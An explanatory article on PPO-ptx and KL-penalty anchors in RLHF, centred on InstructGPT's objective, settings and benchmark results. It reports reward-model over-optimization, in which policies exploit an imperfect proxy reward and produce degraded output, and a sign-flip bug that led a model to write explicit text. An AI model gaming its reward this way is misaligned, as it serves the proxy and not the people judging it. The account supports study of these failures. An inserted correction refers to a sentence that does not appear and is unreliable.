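# Mixing Pretraining Gradients into Reinforcement Learning: Anchoring a Language Model to Data or to a Checkpoint

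## Reward training and what it can make a language model forget

Mixing pretraining gradients into reinforcement learning is a way to train a language model to earn a reward while keeping the abilities it had before. The trainer combines an update that raises the reward with one that raises the probability the model gives to the kind of ordinary text it first learned from. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, named the method PPO-ptx and used it to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They also used a more common safeguard, a penalty on divergence from a stored copy of the model.

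Both devices are anchors, meaning terms in the training objective that hold a model near its earlier behavior. A checkpoint anchor compares the model with a frozen earlier copy of itself, the reference model. A data anchor rewards the model for assigning high probability to a fixed body of data.

### From text to reward

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to make a very large collection of text as probable as possible. In practice it maximizes the log-likelihood,

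average over texts x of Σₜ log π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where π(xₜ | …) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The collection covers a great deal of what people write, so the model picks up translation, reading comprehension and much else that nobody set out to teach it. Ouyang and colleagues remark that GPT-3, the model they started from, adapts to a wide range of tasks but has "poorly characterized behavior". There is no complete list of what such a model can do, and this makes it hard to say later what it has lost.

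Supervised fine-tuning keeps pretraining's log-likelihood objective but changes the training text. For InstructGPT, hired labelers wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the training set had about 13,000 prompts. As Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a weakness of this kind of imitation is that the likelihood objective does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms.

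Reward training therefore works from human judgments of whole answers. The InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the reward model r minimizes

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where σ is the logistic function. The gap between two scores thus stands for the log-odds that a labeler would prefer one answer to the other, and a gap of 1 means a preference about 73% of the time. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the language model (now called the policy) writes its own answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the expected score up. Such training is on-policy, because it uses samples that the model has only just produced.

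Both OpenAI projects used proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In each round, the policy produces a batch of answers, and PPO estimates an advantage for every token, which is how much better the outcome was than expected at that point. It then takes several gradient steps on the batch, making tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Because several steps on one batch can change the policy far too much, PPO tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability at the start of the round. It clips that ratio at, say, 0.8 and 1.2, so that moving further in the favored direction does not improve the training objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, the clipped version averaged 0.82 on a normalized scale, against −0.39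 with no clipping or penalty. But each round starts from the updated policy, with every ratio back at 1, so clipping slows the policy's change without limiting how far it can end up from where it began.

### Measuring the distance

The standard measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) log [ P(y) / Q(y) ].

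KL(P || Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The order of the arguments matters because the average is taken only over outcomes from the first. Reverse KL is KL(policy || reference), averaged over the policy's samples. Forward KL is KL(reference || policy), averaged over the reference model's samples, or over text data when that replaces the reference model.

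Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives the common one probability 0.9 and the rare one 0.1, and reward training gradually pushes the rare answer's probability toward zero.

| Policy's probability of the rare answer | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.144 |
| 0.0001 | 0.105 | 0.596 |
| 0 | 0.105 | infinite |

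In the second row, for instance, reverse KL is 0.99 log(0.99/0.9) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.1) = 0.071. As the policy's probability of giving the rare answer approaches zero, reverse KL levels off at about 0.105, because it averages over the policy's own answers and the rare one almost never appears among them. Forward KL keeps growing because it averages over the reference model's answers, and one in ten of those is still the rare one. If the policy instead starts giving an answer that the reference model would practically never give, reverse KL can become very large while forward KL stays modest.

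Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimize forward KL. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert shows that maximizing the log-likelihood of a fixed dataset is the same as minimizing forward KL from the data distribution to the model, up to a constant that training cannot change.

### Exploiting the reward and forgetting the rest

A policy trained only on reward can fail in two separate ways, and much of the confusion about anchors comes from conflating them.

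One risk of reward training is that the policy exploits the reward model, which predicts human judgments imperfectly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in a synthetic setting. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, and then optimized policies against the proxies. The gold score rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of KL(policy || initial policy), the gold score under reinforcement learning followed the curve d(α − β log d), with constants that depend on the proxy. Larger proxies and more comparison data gave better gold scores.

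Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same pattern with human judges. Light optimization improved their model's summaries of Reddit posts, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The over-optimized summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics roughly kept his meaning but was no longer grammatical English. It began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

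The other failure is forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or behavior during later training. Even a flawless reward model would not prevent it, because expected reward is an average over the training prompts, and an ability that those prompts never use does not affect that average. All of the model's abilities depend on the same parameters, so an update that improves answers to customers' requests may degrade translation, and the reward would not reflect the loss. Jaques, Gu and colleagues raised this concern early, in *Sequence Tutor* (2016). They objected that earlier work on translation and dialogue started from a model pretrained on data and then let reinforcement learning overwrite what it had learned.

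Ouyang and colleagues found losses of this kind in InstructGPT. During reward training, their models fell behind GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension datasets (SQuAD and DROP), a test of commonsense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. They call this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability caused by training a model to follow human preferences. Forgetting is the broader term, since any later training can cause it. The prompts were over 96% English, which could plausibly explain the drop in translation but would hardly explain the drop on SQuAD, which is also in English.

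An anchor may prevent one of these failures but not the other. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that a bug at OpenAI flipped the sign of the reward while a model was being trained to continue stories in a cheerful tone. Flipping the reward alone would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training still pulled the model toward natural language. The anchor kept the model's English fluent but did not correct the reward, and the model learned to write sexually explicit continuations of any opening, however innocent, because labelers had been told to rate such text very low.

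### Where the KL penalty came from

The penalty predates its use in large language models. Jaques and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an earlier architecture, to generate melodies and descriptions of molecules. They kept a fixed copy of the pretrained network and penalized the new network for diverging from it, so that it could learn to follow rules of music theory, for example, without losing what it had learned from real tunes. Retention was an explicit aim. They considered hand-written rewards incomplete and wanted most of the information to keep coming from data.

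Ziegler and colleagues carried the idea over to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. With π for the policy, ρ for the reference model and r for the reward model's score, the policy trains on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ].

The policy writes an answer y, and both models compute its probability. The more probable the answer is under the policy than under the other model, the more is subtracted from the reward. Averaged over the policy's answers, the amount subtracted is β times the reverse KL, so β sets how much a given distance reduces the reward. Runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances, so for some experiments the researchers adjusted β during training to hit a target, 10 nats for the cheerful continuations and 6 for the vividly descriptive ones. They also printed continuations from a model trained without the penalty, using an automatic sentiment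 score as the reward. These are strings of upbeat fragments, with phrases like "Love this ride instantly" next to runs of repeated adverbs.

They gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied, it stops the policy from moving out of the range where the reward model is valid, and in the story tasks it keeps the text coherent and on topic, which the labelers were not asked to judge. Stiennon and colleagues, who used their supervised summarizer as the reference model, gave only the first two reasons. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT's penalty is meant to mitigate over-optimization of the reward model. None of these three papers lists keeping old abilities as a purpose of the penalty, as the earlier work on melodies did.

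How well the KL penalty serves its remaining purpose is less settled than its popularity suggests. When Gao and colleagues varied β, the gold score depended only on the policy's KL distance from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping training early, though they warn that the result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. A fixed KL budget is still the consensus recipe, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), who analyze how large it should be in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and K is the budget in nats. The sensible budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, and ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. Their experiments selected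 or reweighted the outputs of a fixed model, so the fit may not carry over to PPO. Both studies are about reward, and neither tests whether a policy that stays within budget keeps other abilities, such as translating French.

Some developers have dropped the penalty. Lambert reports that the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and the Kimi models use none, and he points out that rewards a program can verify, such as the correctness of a final answer, are much less prone to over-optimization than a learned reward model. It seems right that the penalty matters less when the reward is harder to exploit. But this leaves open what happens to abilities the reward does not measure, which the penalty may also have been protecting.

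The alternative is to anchor the model to data. Ouyang and colleagues saw regressions even in models trained with the KL penalty, so they added training on pretraining text alongside the reward, a method called PPO-ptx. Lambert lists this pretraining term among regularizers that were mostly temporary, added to stabilize one setup and removed to simplify the next generation of models.

The KL penalty compares the policy with the checkpoint on answers to the training prompts, while the pretraining term measures how well the policy predicts text unrelated to those prompts. The two anchors may therefore preserve different behavior, even though the checkpoint acquired its abilities from the data. Which one preserves more of the model's broad behavior, including behavior that nobody thought to test?

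*Correction to one sentence above: in the paragraph on developers who dropped the penalty, the sentence beginning "As an argument about exploitation" came out garbled. It should read: "As an argument about exploitation this is reasonable: a guard matters less when there is less to guard against."*

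## How PPO-ptx mixes pretraining gradients into reinforcement learning

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with both a KL penalty, which anchors the model to a checkpoint, and a pretraining term, which anchors it to data. They call the models trained without the pretraining term "PPO" and, unless they note otherwise, use "InstructGPT" for the models trained with both anchors.

### The objective

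With π, ρ and r as before, PPO-ptx maximizes

average over (x, y) of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) ] + γ · average over z of [ log π(z) ].

In the first average, x is a prompt that a customer submitted to OpenAI's API, and y is an answer that the policy has just written. The bracketed term is the penalized reward that Ziegler and colleagues used. In the second average, z is a passage drawn at random from GPT-3's training data, and log π(z) is the log-likelihood that pretraining maximizes. The second average involves no answer, score or reference model. Setting γ = 0 removes this average and leaves ordinary PPO with a KL penalty.

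InstructGPT used β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8. The value of β is fairly easy to interpret because the reward has a known scale, on which a one-point gap corresponds to a 73% preference. At β = 0.02, the policy loses one point of reward for every 50 nats of divergence from the reference model. The penalty is therefore light over short distances. A policy 10 nats away would lose only 0.2 points, which corresponds to a preference of about 55%. The value of γ is much harder to interpret because of how the update works.

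The two anchors reach the parameters by different routes. The KL penalty is part of the reward. The log-ratio for a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens, so the trainer can subtract a share of the penalty at each token. PPO then converts the penalized rewards into advantages. The pretraining term skips all of this. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, make the separation explicit by writing the objective as PPO's clipped objective plus a weighted log-likelihood. If one ignores the clipping, the gradient is

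average of Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + γ · average of Σₜ ∇ log π(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁),

where Aₜ is the advantage of the t-th token.

Both halves of the PPO-ptx gradient adjust the log-probabilities of tokens, and they differ only in which tokens they adjust and how they weight them. Tokens in the policy's own answers are weighted by the advantage, which can be positive or negative, while all tokens in pretraining text get the same weight, γ. The pretraining term therefore acts like a policy gradient on text the policy did not write, with every token treated as an equally good choice.

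### One update

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning ran in iterations of 512 episodes, each consisting of one prompt, one answer and one score.

1. The policy samples an answer to each of 512 prompts, at temperature 1 (that is, from its unaltered probabilities) and at no more than 1,000 tokens.
2. A 6-billion-parameter reward model scores each answer. The reference model computes the probability of every token in it, which gives the KL penalty.
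3. A value network, also of 6 billion parameters, predicts how much reward to expect at each point. The trainer compares these predictions with the actual rewards to get the advantages.
4. The trainer splits the 512 episodes at random into eight minibatches of 64.
5. For each minibatch, it computes the PPO gradient and stores it in a buffer. It then computes the log-likelihood gradient on pretraining text, multiplies that by 27.8 and adds it to the same buffer.
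6. The optimizer takes a step along the sum, and the trainer moves on to the next minibatch. After one pass through all eight, the policy writes new answers.

Ouyang and colleagues used eight pretraining examples for every episode. Each iteration had 512 episodes and therefore 4,096 pretraining examples, or 512 per minibatch if the trainer spread them evenly. The whole run had 256,000 episodes, which works out to 500 iterations, 4,000 optimizer steps and about 2 million pretraining examples. If every example had filled the model's context of about 2,000 tokens, the total would have been roughly 4 billion tokens. The reinforcement learning episodes drew on far less varied data, about 31,000 distinct prompts, each used around eight times.

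The two gradients are added in one buffer, so they can cancel before the optimizer updates the parameters. If the reward gradient would raise a parameter and the pretraining gradient would lower it, the optimizer uses only the difference. Alternating separate updates would instead move the parameter one way and then back.

The optimizer also affects what γ does. InstructGPT used Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so multiplying the whole objective by ten would change very little. The coefficient γ mainly controls how each step is divided between pretraining text and reward. Raising it strengthens the anchor but also slows learning from the reward.

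### Why γ and β are not comparable

The ratio of γ (27.8) to β (0.02) is 1,390, but it doesn't measure the relative strength of the data and checkpoint anchors because the coefficients multiply different quantities. β multiplies a log-ratio between two models, which is zero when training starts and grows as they diverge, whereas γ multiplies the log-probability of text, which is large in magnitude from the start and would stay large even if the model were perfectly preserved.

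Ouyang and colleagues do not specify how they normalized the two losses in either the definition of the objective or the appendix on training settings. As written, log π(z) is a sum over all the tokens in a passage, but training code often averages over tokens instead. If a passage has 1,000 tokens and the model's loss is 3 nats on each, the sum is 3,000 nats and the average is 3, so the same γ gives the pretraining term 1,000 times as much weight when the loss is summed. The PPO loss is ambiguous in the same way, because code can sum or average it over the tokens of an answer.

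One of their ablations suggests that the code averages the pretraining term over examples rather than summing it. They varied the amount of pretraining text while holding γ constant, and described the effect of more text as a better estimate of the pretraining gradient. If the code had summed over examples, more text would also have made the term stronger. It remains unclear whether the code averages over the tokens within each example. A γ of 27.8 may therefore produce an anchor of a very different strength in another training program, so anyone reusing the method would do better to try a range of values.

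### Tuning the mix

The same ablation shows that the amount of pretraining text matters even when its nominal weight stays the same. Ouyang and colleagues tried 4, 8 and 32 pretraining examples per episode. With 4, the loss on the pretraining distribution often rose during training. With 32, human ratings were better in preliminary experiments, but training took a few times as long. They settled on 8, which took twice as long to train as a run with no pretraining mix.

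If the code did average over examples, all three ratios gave the same expected gradient and differed only in noise. A data anchor with the right weight can thus still fail because each step samples too little text. The choice of 8 was also a compromise to limit compute, and the results at 32 suggest that InstructGPT may not have gotten the method's full benefit.

Ouyang and colleagues began mixing in pretraining text before reinforcement learning. To make the initial policy, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on the labelers' demonstrations for two epochs (passes through the data), with 10% pretraining text mixed in. They had compared shares of 0%, 10% and 50%, and one epoch with two. Only the 10% setting stood out in human ratings, though they add that final performance did not seem sensitive to these choices.

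The initial policy also served as the reference model, so the KL penalty held InstructGPT near a checkpoint that had already been trained on a little pretraining text. The PPO models started from the same kind of checkpoint, so comparing PPO with PPO-ptx isolates the effect of pretraining text during reinforcement learning. The supervised baseline in the results is a different model, trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs.

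The pretraining term also made training more stable. For the 1.3-billion and 6-billion-parameter policies, Ouyang and colleagues tried learning rates from 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵. Without the pretraining mix, every run with a rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged. Adding the mix made results less sensitive to the learning rate. The researchers do not explain why. Because Adam rescales gradients, a large gradient from pretraining text may leave a smaller part of each step for the noisier reward gradient. If so, some of the added stability would come from learning the reward more slowly, which a lower learning rate could also achieve.

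Other settings mattered less. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a batch of 512 episodes got the best human ratings among sizes from 64 to 1,024, and training beyond 256,000 episodes did not help. Minibatches of 32 did slightly better than those of 64, but the final models used 64 because it made fuller use of the processors. The KL penalty was still needed alongside the pretraining term, since human ratings were poor when its coefficient, β, was zero.

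### What each anchor costs

Anchoring to a checkpoint takes extra memory. Zheng and colleagues point out that PPO has to coordinate four models (the policy, the value network, the reward model and the reference model), and they give this as one reason it is hard to scale up. InstructGPT's reward model and value network stayed at 6 billion parameters for every size of policy, but the reference model had to be as large as the policy. The largest version therefore needed a second model of 175 billion parameters, whose weights alone take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

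The reference model takes little compute to run, however. Its weights are never updated, so it needs only a forward pass, the computation that turns a text into token probabilities. Because the answer is already complete, the model can process all the tokens in parallel.

A data anchor needs no extra model, but it takes much more computation than a checkpoint anchor. Each pretraining example requires a forward pass and a backward pass, which computes the gradient and by the usual rule of thumb takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. One example therefore takes about as much computation as three passes of the reference model over a text of the same length, and eight examples per episode take about as much as 24. Training time only doubled, probably because everything else in training is slow, especially sampling answers one token at a time.

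Anchoring to data also requires access to the data. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 and could draw on the original dataset. A developer who downloads someone else's model always has a checkpoint to compare with but often lacks the training text, and must find or generate a substitute. PPO-ptx uses both anchors, so it has all of these drawbacks.

### Later use of the term

Zheng and colleagues, at Fudan University and ByteDance, included the pretraining loss in PPO-max, their recipe for stable training, to reduce the alignment tax. They tested it on a Chinese model with C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 disciplines. Scores fell after PPO, but they fell less when pretraining data was added. Their account is not quite consistent, since the PPO-max recipe includes the pretraining loss but the chart of C-Eval results shows PPO-max and PPO-ptx as separate models. The PPO-max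 model in the chart was probably trained without that loss.

The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) and the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), all from other Chinese developers, also describe a term of this kind. They differ from InstructGPT and from one another in almost every setting.

| Model | Text in the data anchor | Amount, relative to reinforcement learning data | Weight of the term | Checkpoint anchor |
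|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Random GPT-3 training text | 8 times | 27.8 | KL penalty, β = 0.02 |
| Qwen | Pretraining data | Much larger | No figure given | KL penalty, β = 0.04 |
| InternLM2 | Pretraining data | About half | 0.5 | KL penalty, β = 0.01 |
| Kimi K2 | Hand-selected samples | No figure given | No figure given | None in the stated objective |

Qwen's developers agree with Ouyang and colleagues that the method needs a lot of text, and they call it imperative to use far more pretraining data than PPO data. In their experience, a coefficient that is too large hinders the learning of the reward, while one that is too small barely reduces the alignment tax. They also report that, with their reward model, the KL penalty was enough to counteract the tax on benchmarks outside code and mathematics, such as tests of common sense and reading comprehension. This conflicts with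 the InstructGPT results, where declines in reading comprehension were the reason for adding the pretraining term. The *Qwen Technical Report* gives no figures for its claim about the KL penalty, so it is hard to judge how reliable it is.

InternLM2's developers did roughly the opposite of what Qwen's developers recommend. They used about half as much pretraining data as PPO data, a sixteenth of InstructGPT's proportion if both teams counted examples. They conclude that reinforcement learning had little impact on examination benchmarks, and most of the scores for the 7-billion-parameter chat model support this. Its score went from 63.8 to 63.7 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 60.9 to 60.8 on C-Eval. Some abilities did suffer, and its score on a set of Chinese mathematics problems fell from 43.1 to 38.0. But the *InternLM2 Technical Report* does not compare the model with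 one trained without the pretraining loss, so the KL penalty or the learning rate of only 10⁻⁶ could equally explain the stable scores.

InternLM2 also used a data anchor to preserve one particular ability, handling long documents. Its developers kept using long-context pretraining data during both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The data came from books and from code repositories, whose files they joined into sequences of 32,000 tokens. Short customer prompts would hardly exercise this ability, and a KL penalty computed on short answers would barely increase if the model lost it.

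Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also uses a "PTX loss", but computes it on hand-selected, high-quality samples instead of PPO-ptx's pretraining data. The developers added the loss to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the limited set of tasks in its reinforcement learning. They write that it substantially improved generalization across domains, but they show no comparison that would let a reader check this.

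The loss has a more prominent part in Kimi K2 than the pretraining term had in InstructGPT, because the rest of the objective contains no fixed anchor. For each problem, the previous version of the policy writes several answers, and training minimizes the average of

( r(x, y) − r̄(x) − τ log[ π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ] )²,

where r̄(x) is the mean reward of those answers and π_old is the previous policy. The expression is zero when the log-ratio equals (r − r̄)/τ, so training makes an answer more probable to the extent that it beat the average, and a larger τ means a smaller change. This resembles a KL penalty, but π_old moves forward with each round. Like PPO's clipping, it slows the policy down without tying it to a starting point. In the objective as the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes it, only the PTX loss refers to something that stays the same throughout training.

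A random sample of pretraining text covers whatever the model first learned from, including things nobody would think to select, while a hand-selected set covers what the developers considered valuable. The hand-selected set may preserve those abilities more efficiently, since no computation goes into poor text. But training on it is more like continued supervised fine-tuning than continued pretraining, and it doesn't directly protect behavior that the selection left out.

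It is hard to tell whether developers still use such a term in 2026. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on the successor model, describes a reinforcement learning objective that again penalizes distance from the previous policy, but its account of the algorithm does not mention a PTX loss. This is weak evidence that Moonshot dropped the loss, because the formula for Kimi K2 also omitted it, and the developers described it separately in a list of additions. Researchers are still studying the approach. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) includes experiments on retaining pretraining data during reinforcement learning and a comparison with KL regularization.

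### A similar term in preference optimization

Some developers add a log-likelihood term to a different kind of training, and it is easy to confuse with the pretraining term. Direct preference optimization dispenses with the reward model and with sampling. It trains the policy on pairs of answers that people have already compared, y⁺ preferred and y⁻ rejected, by minimizing

−log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / ρ(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / ρ(y⁻|x) ] ).

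This loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 10 nats and that of the rejected answer by 30, the gap grows by 20 nats and the loss falls, but the preferred answer becomes about 22,000 times less probable. Adding the log-likelihood of the preferred answer, y⁺, to the objective counteracts this drop.

The added term has the same form as the pretraining term, log π of a given text, but the text consists of preferred answers to the training prompts. It supports the behavior that the training is meant to teach and gives no direct support to abilities that those prompts never call on. Zheng and colleagues use a likelihood term on preferred answers when training their reward model, where it has no direct effect on what the policy retains.

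## What the InstructGPT experiments found

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues ran the original experiment on the pretraining term with GPT-3 models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. At each size, they compared GPT-3 with PPO, which has only the KL penalty, and PPO-ptx, which has both the KL penalty and the pretraining term. They used public benchmarks to test which abilities the models kept after reinforcement learning.

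### Losses and recoveries

In SQuADv2 and DROP, the model reads a passage and answers questions about it. DROP's questions need an extra step, such as finding the second-largest age group in a list of percentages. Both use an F1 score from 0 to 100, which rises as the model gives more of the reference answer's words and falls with every extra word. BLEU scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a human translation. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible ending for a paragraph.

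The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models in few-shot tests, where the prompt begins with worked examples. The two reading tests used four other passages with their questions as examples, and the remaining two tests used fifteen solved items.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 101% |
| DROP (F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
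| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 0.791 | 0.759 | 0.820 | 191% |

PPO lowered the model's translation score by a third and its SQuADv2 score by a quarter. With the pretraining term (PPO-ptx), the SQuADv2 score recovered completely, the DROP and translation scores regained about three-quarters of what they had lost, and the HellaSwag score ended above GPT-3's. On QuAC, a set of linked questions about a passage, the score fell from 45.4 to 36.0 under PPO but reached 47.0 under PPO-ptx. PPO did not lower scores on every task. On RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if a passage supports a conclusion, accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.711 under PPO and to 0.765 under PPO-ptx. Accuracy at labeling the sentiment of film reviews stayed at about 94% throughout.

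Adding the pretraining term did not change labelers' preferences much, though the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3.

The pretraining term helped much less in zero-shot tests, where the prompt has an instruction but no worked examples. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.53, PPO 13.08 and PPO-ptx 15.23, so the term recovered only about 15% of the lost points. The 6-billion-parameter model did worse on zero-shot DROP with the term (10.64) than without it (12.34). On zero-shot SQuADv2, the largest model recovered more than three-quarters of its lost points, but the two smaller ones recovered almost none. The 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 51.97 to 45.37 under PPO and scored 45.46 under PPO-ptx.

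Part of the zero-shot loss may be a change in the style of the answers. The supervised baseline, which had no reinforcement learning, scored 15.79 on zero-shot DROP but 35.85 when given worked examples, slightly above GPT-3. It could evidently still do the task once the prompt showed what an answer should look like. F1 penalizes the extra words when a model has learned to answer in full sentences. If the reference answer is "25 to 44", the correct answer "The second largest group was people aged 25 to 44" scores only about 50. Human ratings also suggest that the models' reading comprehension had not declined in general. When a customer's task included its own source text, the models trained with PPO made up information less often than GPT-3 did.

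Style is a less convincing explanation for the few-shot losses, because the examples in the prompt show the format and PPO still fell 7.5 points on DROP and 17.8 on SQuADv2. We also can't tell from the supervised baseline how much of the loss came before reinforcement learning, because PPO started from a different policy, which has no column in the main results table.

### Turning up each anchor

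A stronger KL penalty would be a simpler fix than the pretraining term if it improved scores as much, because the penalty was already in use and needs no extra data. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with two sweeps on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, one varying the weight of the pretraining term and the other the weight of the KL penalty.

The first experiment varied γ, the weight of the pretraining term. At values of 20 or more, the regressions on SQuADv2 and DROP disappeared, though in the finished 1.3-billion-parameter model they disappeared only in few-shot tests. The reward on held-out prompts fell as γ rose, but in one range the benchmarks recovered and the reward dropped only slightly. Human ratings hardly depended on the exact value. Some tasks were more sensitive to γ than others, but a single value, 27.8, seemed to work well at all three model sizes.

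For the second sweep, they removed the pretraining term and raised β, the weight of the KL penalty, as high as 2.0, which is 100 times the default. The reference model was the original GPT-3, whose reading scores they were trying to recover. Neither benchmark score recovered fully, and the reward fell sharply at high β. Using the initial policy as the reference gave similar results. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's public announcement of InstructGPT, covers the comparison in one footnote, which says that mixing in pretraining data was more effective than simply raising the KL coefficient.

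The failure at β = 2.0 is surprising. At that weight, half a nat of divergence subtracts a full point from the reward, so the policy maximizes its total reward by answering customers almost exactly as the reference model would. Yet this heavy pressure to imitate GPT-3 did not restore GPT-3's reading scores. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data distribution is critical for keeping the pretrained model's capabilities. On this interpretation, a policy can match GPT-3 on customers' prompts and still differ from it on passages from SQuADv2.

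Noise is another possible explanation, which the sweep does not rule out. PPO estimates the penalty from sampled answers, so a β 100 times larger also makes the random error in the penalty 100 times larger, and noisy updates can damage a model by themselves. A separate run gives this explanation some support. Early in training, the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model scored better than GPT-3 on both SQuADv2 and DROP. If the runs in the β sweep started from the same initial policy, leaving that policy unchanged would have avoided the regression, though the model would have learned nothing from the reward. A very strong penalty toward the initial policy should come close to that, but it reportedly did no better. This suggests that the parameters were drifting in ways the penalty failed to prevent, either because of noise or because the change did not show up on the customers' prompts.

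With the pretraining term, the best β was far lower. Human ratings of the answers were best when β was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor when it was 0 or 2. This fits the idea that a light KL penalty limits exploitation of the reward model while the pretraining term limits forgetting. Because the ratings covered answers to customers' prompts, they are evidence only about limiting exploitation.

Even with both anchors, forgetting continued slowly. The run that began with scores above GPT-3's lasted 512,000 episodes, twice the usual number, and used three random seeds. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP gradually fell to slightly below GPT-3's. InstructGPT's good benchmark results therefore depend partly on when training stopped. A larger γ or more pretraining text per step might have kept the scores up for longer, but the longer runs used the default settings.

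### Bias, toxicity and truthfulness

A term that rewards the model for predicting pretraining text cannot separate useful abilities from bad habits. Ouyang and colleagues also tested for some of the bad habits, and several of those results moved back toward GPT-3's, along with the reading scores.

CrowS-Pairs consists of 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ in a detail associated with a social group, such as whether an especially hard worker is named Carl or Jerome. The test converts the model's probabilities for the two sentences into a two-way choice and measures the entropy of that choice. An entropy of 1 bit means the model gives both sentences equal probability, and lower values mean it favors one more strongly. For the largest models, the average was 0.410 for GPT-3, 0.326 for PPO and 0.413 for PPO-ptx. If every pair had the same odds, these averages would correspond to splits of about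 92–8, 94–6 and 92–8. PPO-ptx also returned to GPT-3's level at the two smaller sizes, and at all three sizes on Winogender, a similar test about gender and occupations.

The return toward GPT-3 depended on the prompt. When an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased came before the sentences, the largest models' entropy on CrowS-Pairs was 0.362 for GPT-3, 0.270 for PPO and 0.243 for PPO-ptx, so the pretraining term moved the model further from GPT-3. This is probably because the test without an instruction measures the probability of bare text, which is what the pretraining term trains, whereas an instruction makes the input more like the prompts used for reward training. If so, PPO-ptx behaves like GPT-3 on ordinary text but quite differently when given instructions.

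It is debatable whether the return to GPT-3's entropy is an improvement. By this measure, a less certain model is less biased, so the pretraining term undid an increase in bias. But Ouyang and colleagues observe that the instructed models seem more certain of their outputs whether or not those outputs are stereotypical. If so, entropy is measuring confidence more than bias.

Adding the pretraining term also undid PPO's small reduction in toxicity. The researchers had models continue the openings of sentences, many of them offensive, and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity detector. At 1.3 billion parameters and without any instruction, the average score was 0.228 for GPT-3, 0.213 for PPO and 0.228 for PPO-ptx. The larger models followed the same pattern.

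TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Models trained to judge answers classified each answer as true or false, and as informative or not. The scores below are the share of the largest models' answers that were both true and informative.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six example questions with answers | 0.251 | 0.752 | 0.689 |
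| Instruction to answer only when certain | 0.226 | 0.382 | 0.494 |
| Both | 0.242 | 0.588 | 0.315 |

PPO-ptx lost a little of PPO's large gain with the example questions, and most of it with the examples and the instruction together. It scored higher than PPO only with the instruction alone. In that test, 88% of PPO's answers were true but only 38% were both true and informative, presumably because it often followed the instruction to say it had no comment. PPO-ptx's answers were slightly less often true (82%) but more often informative.

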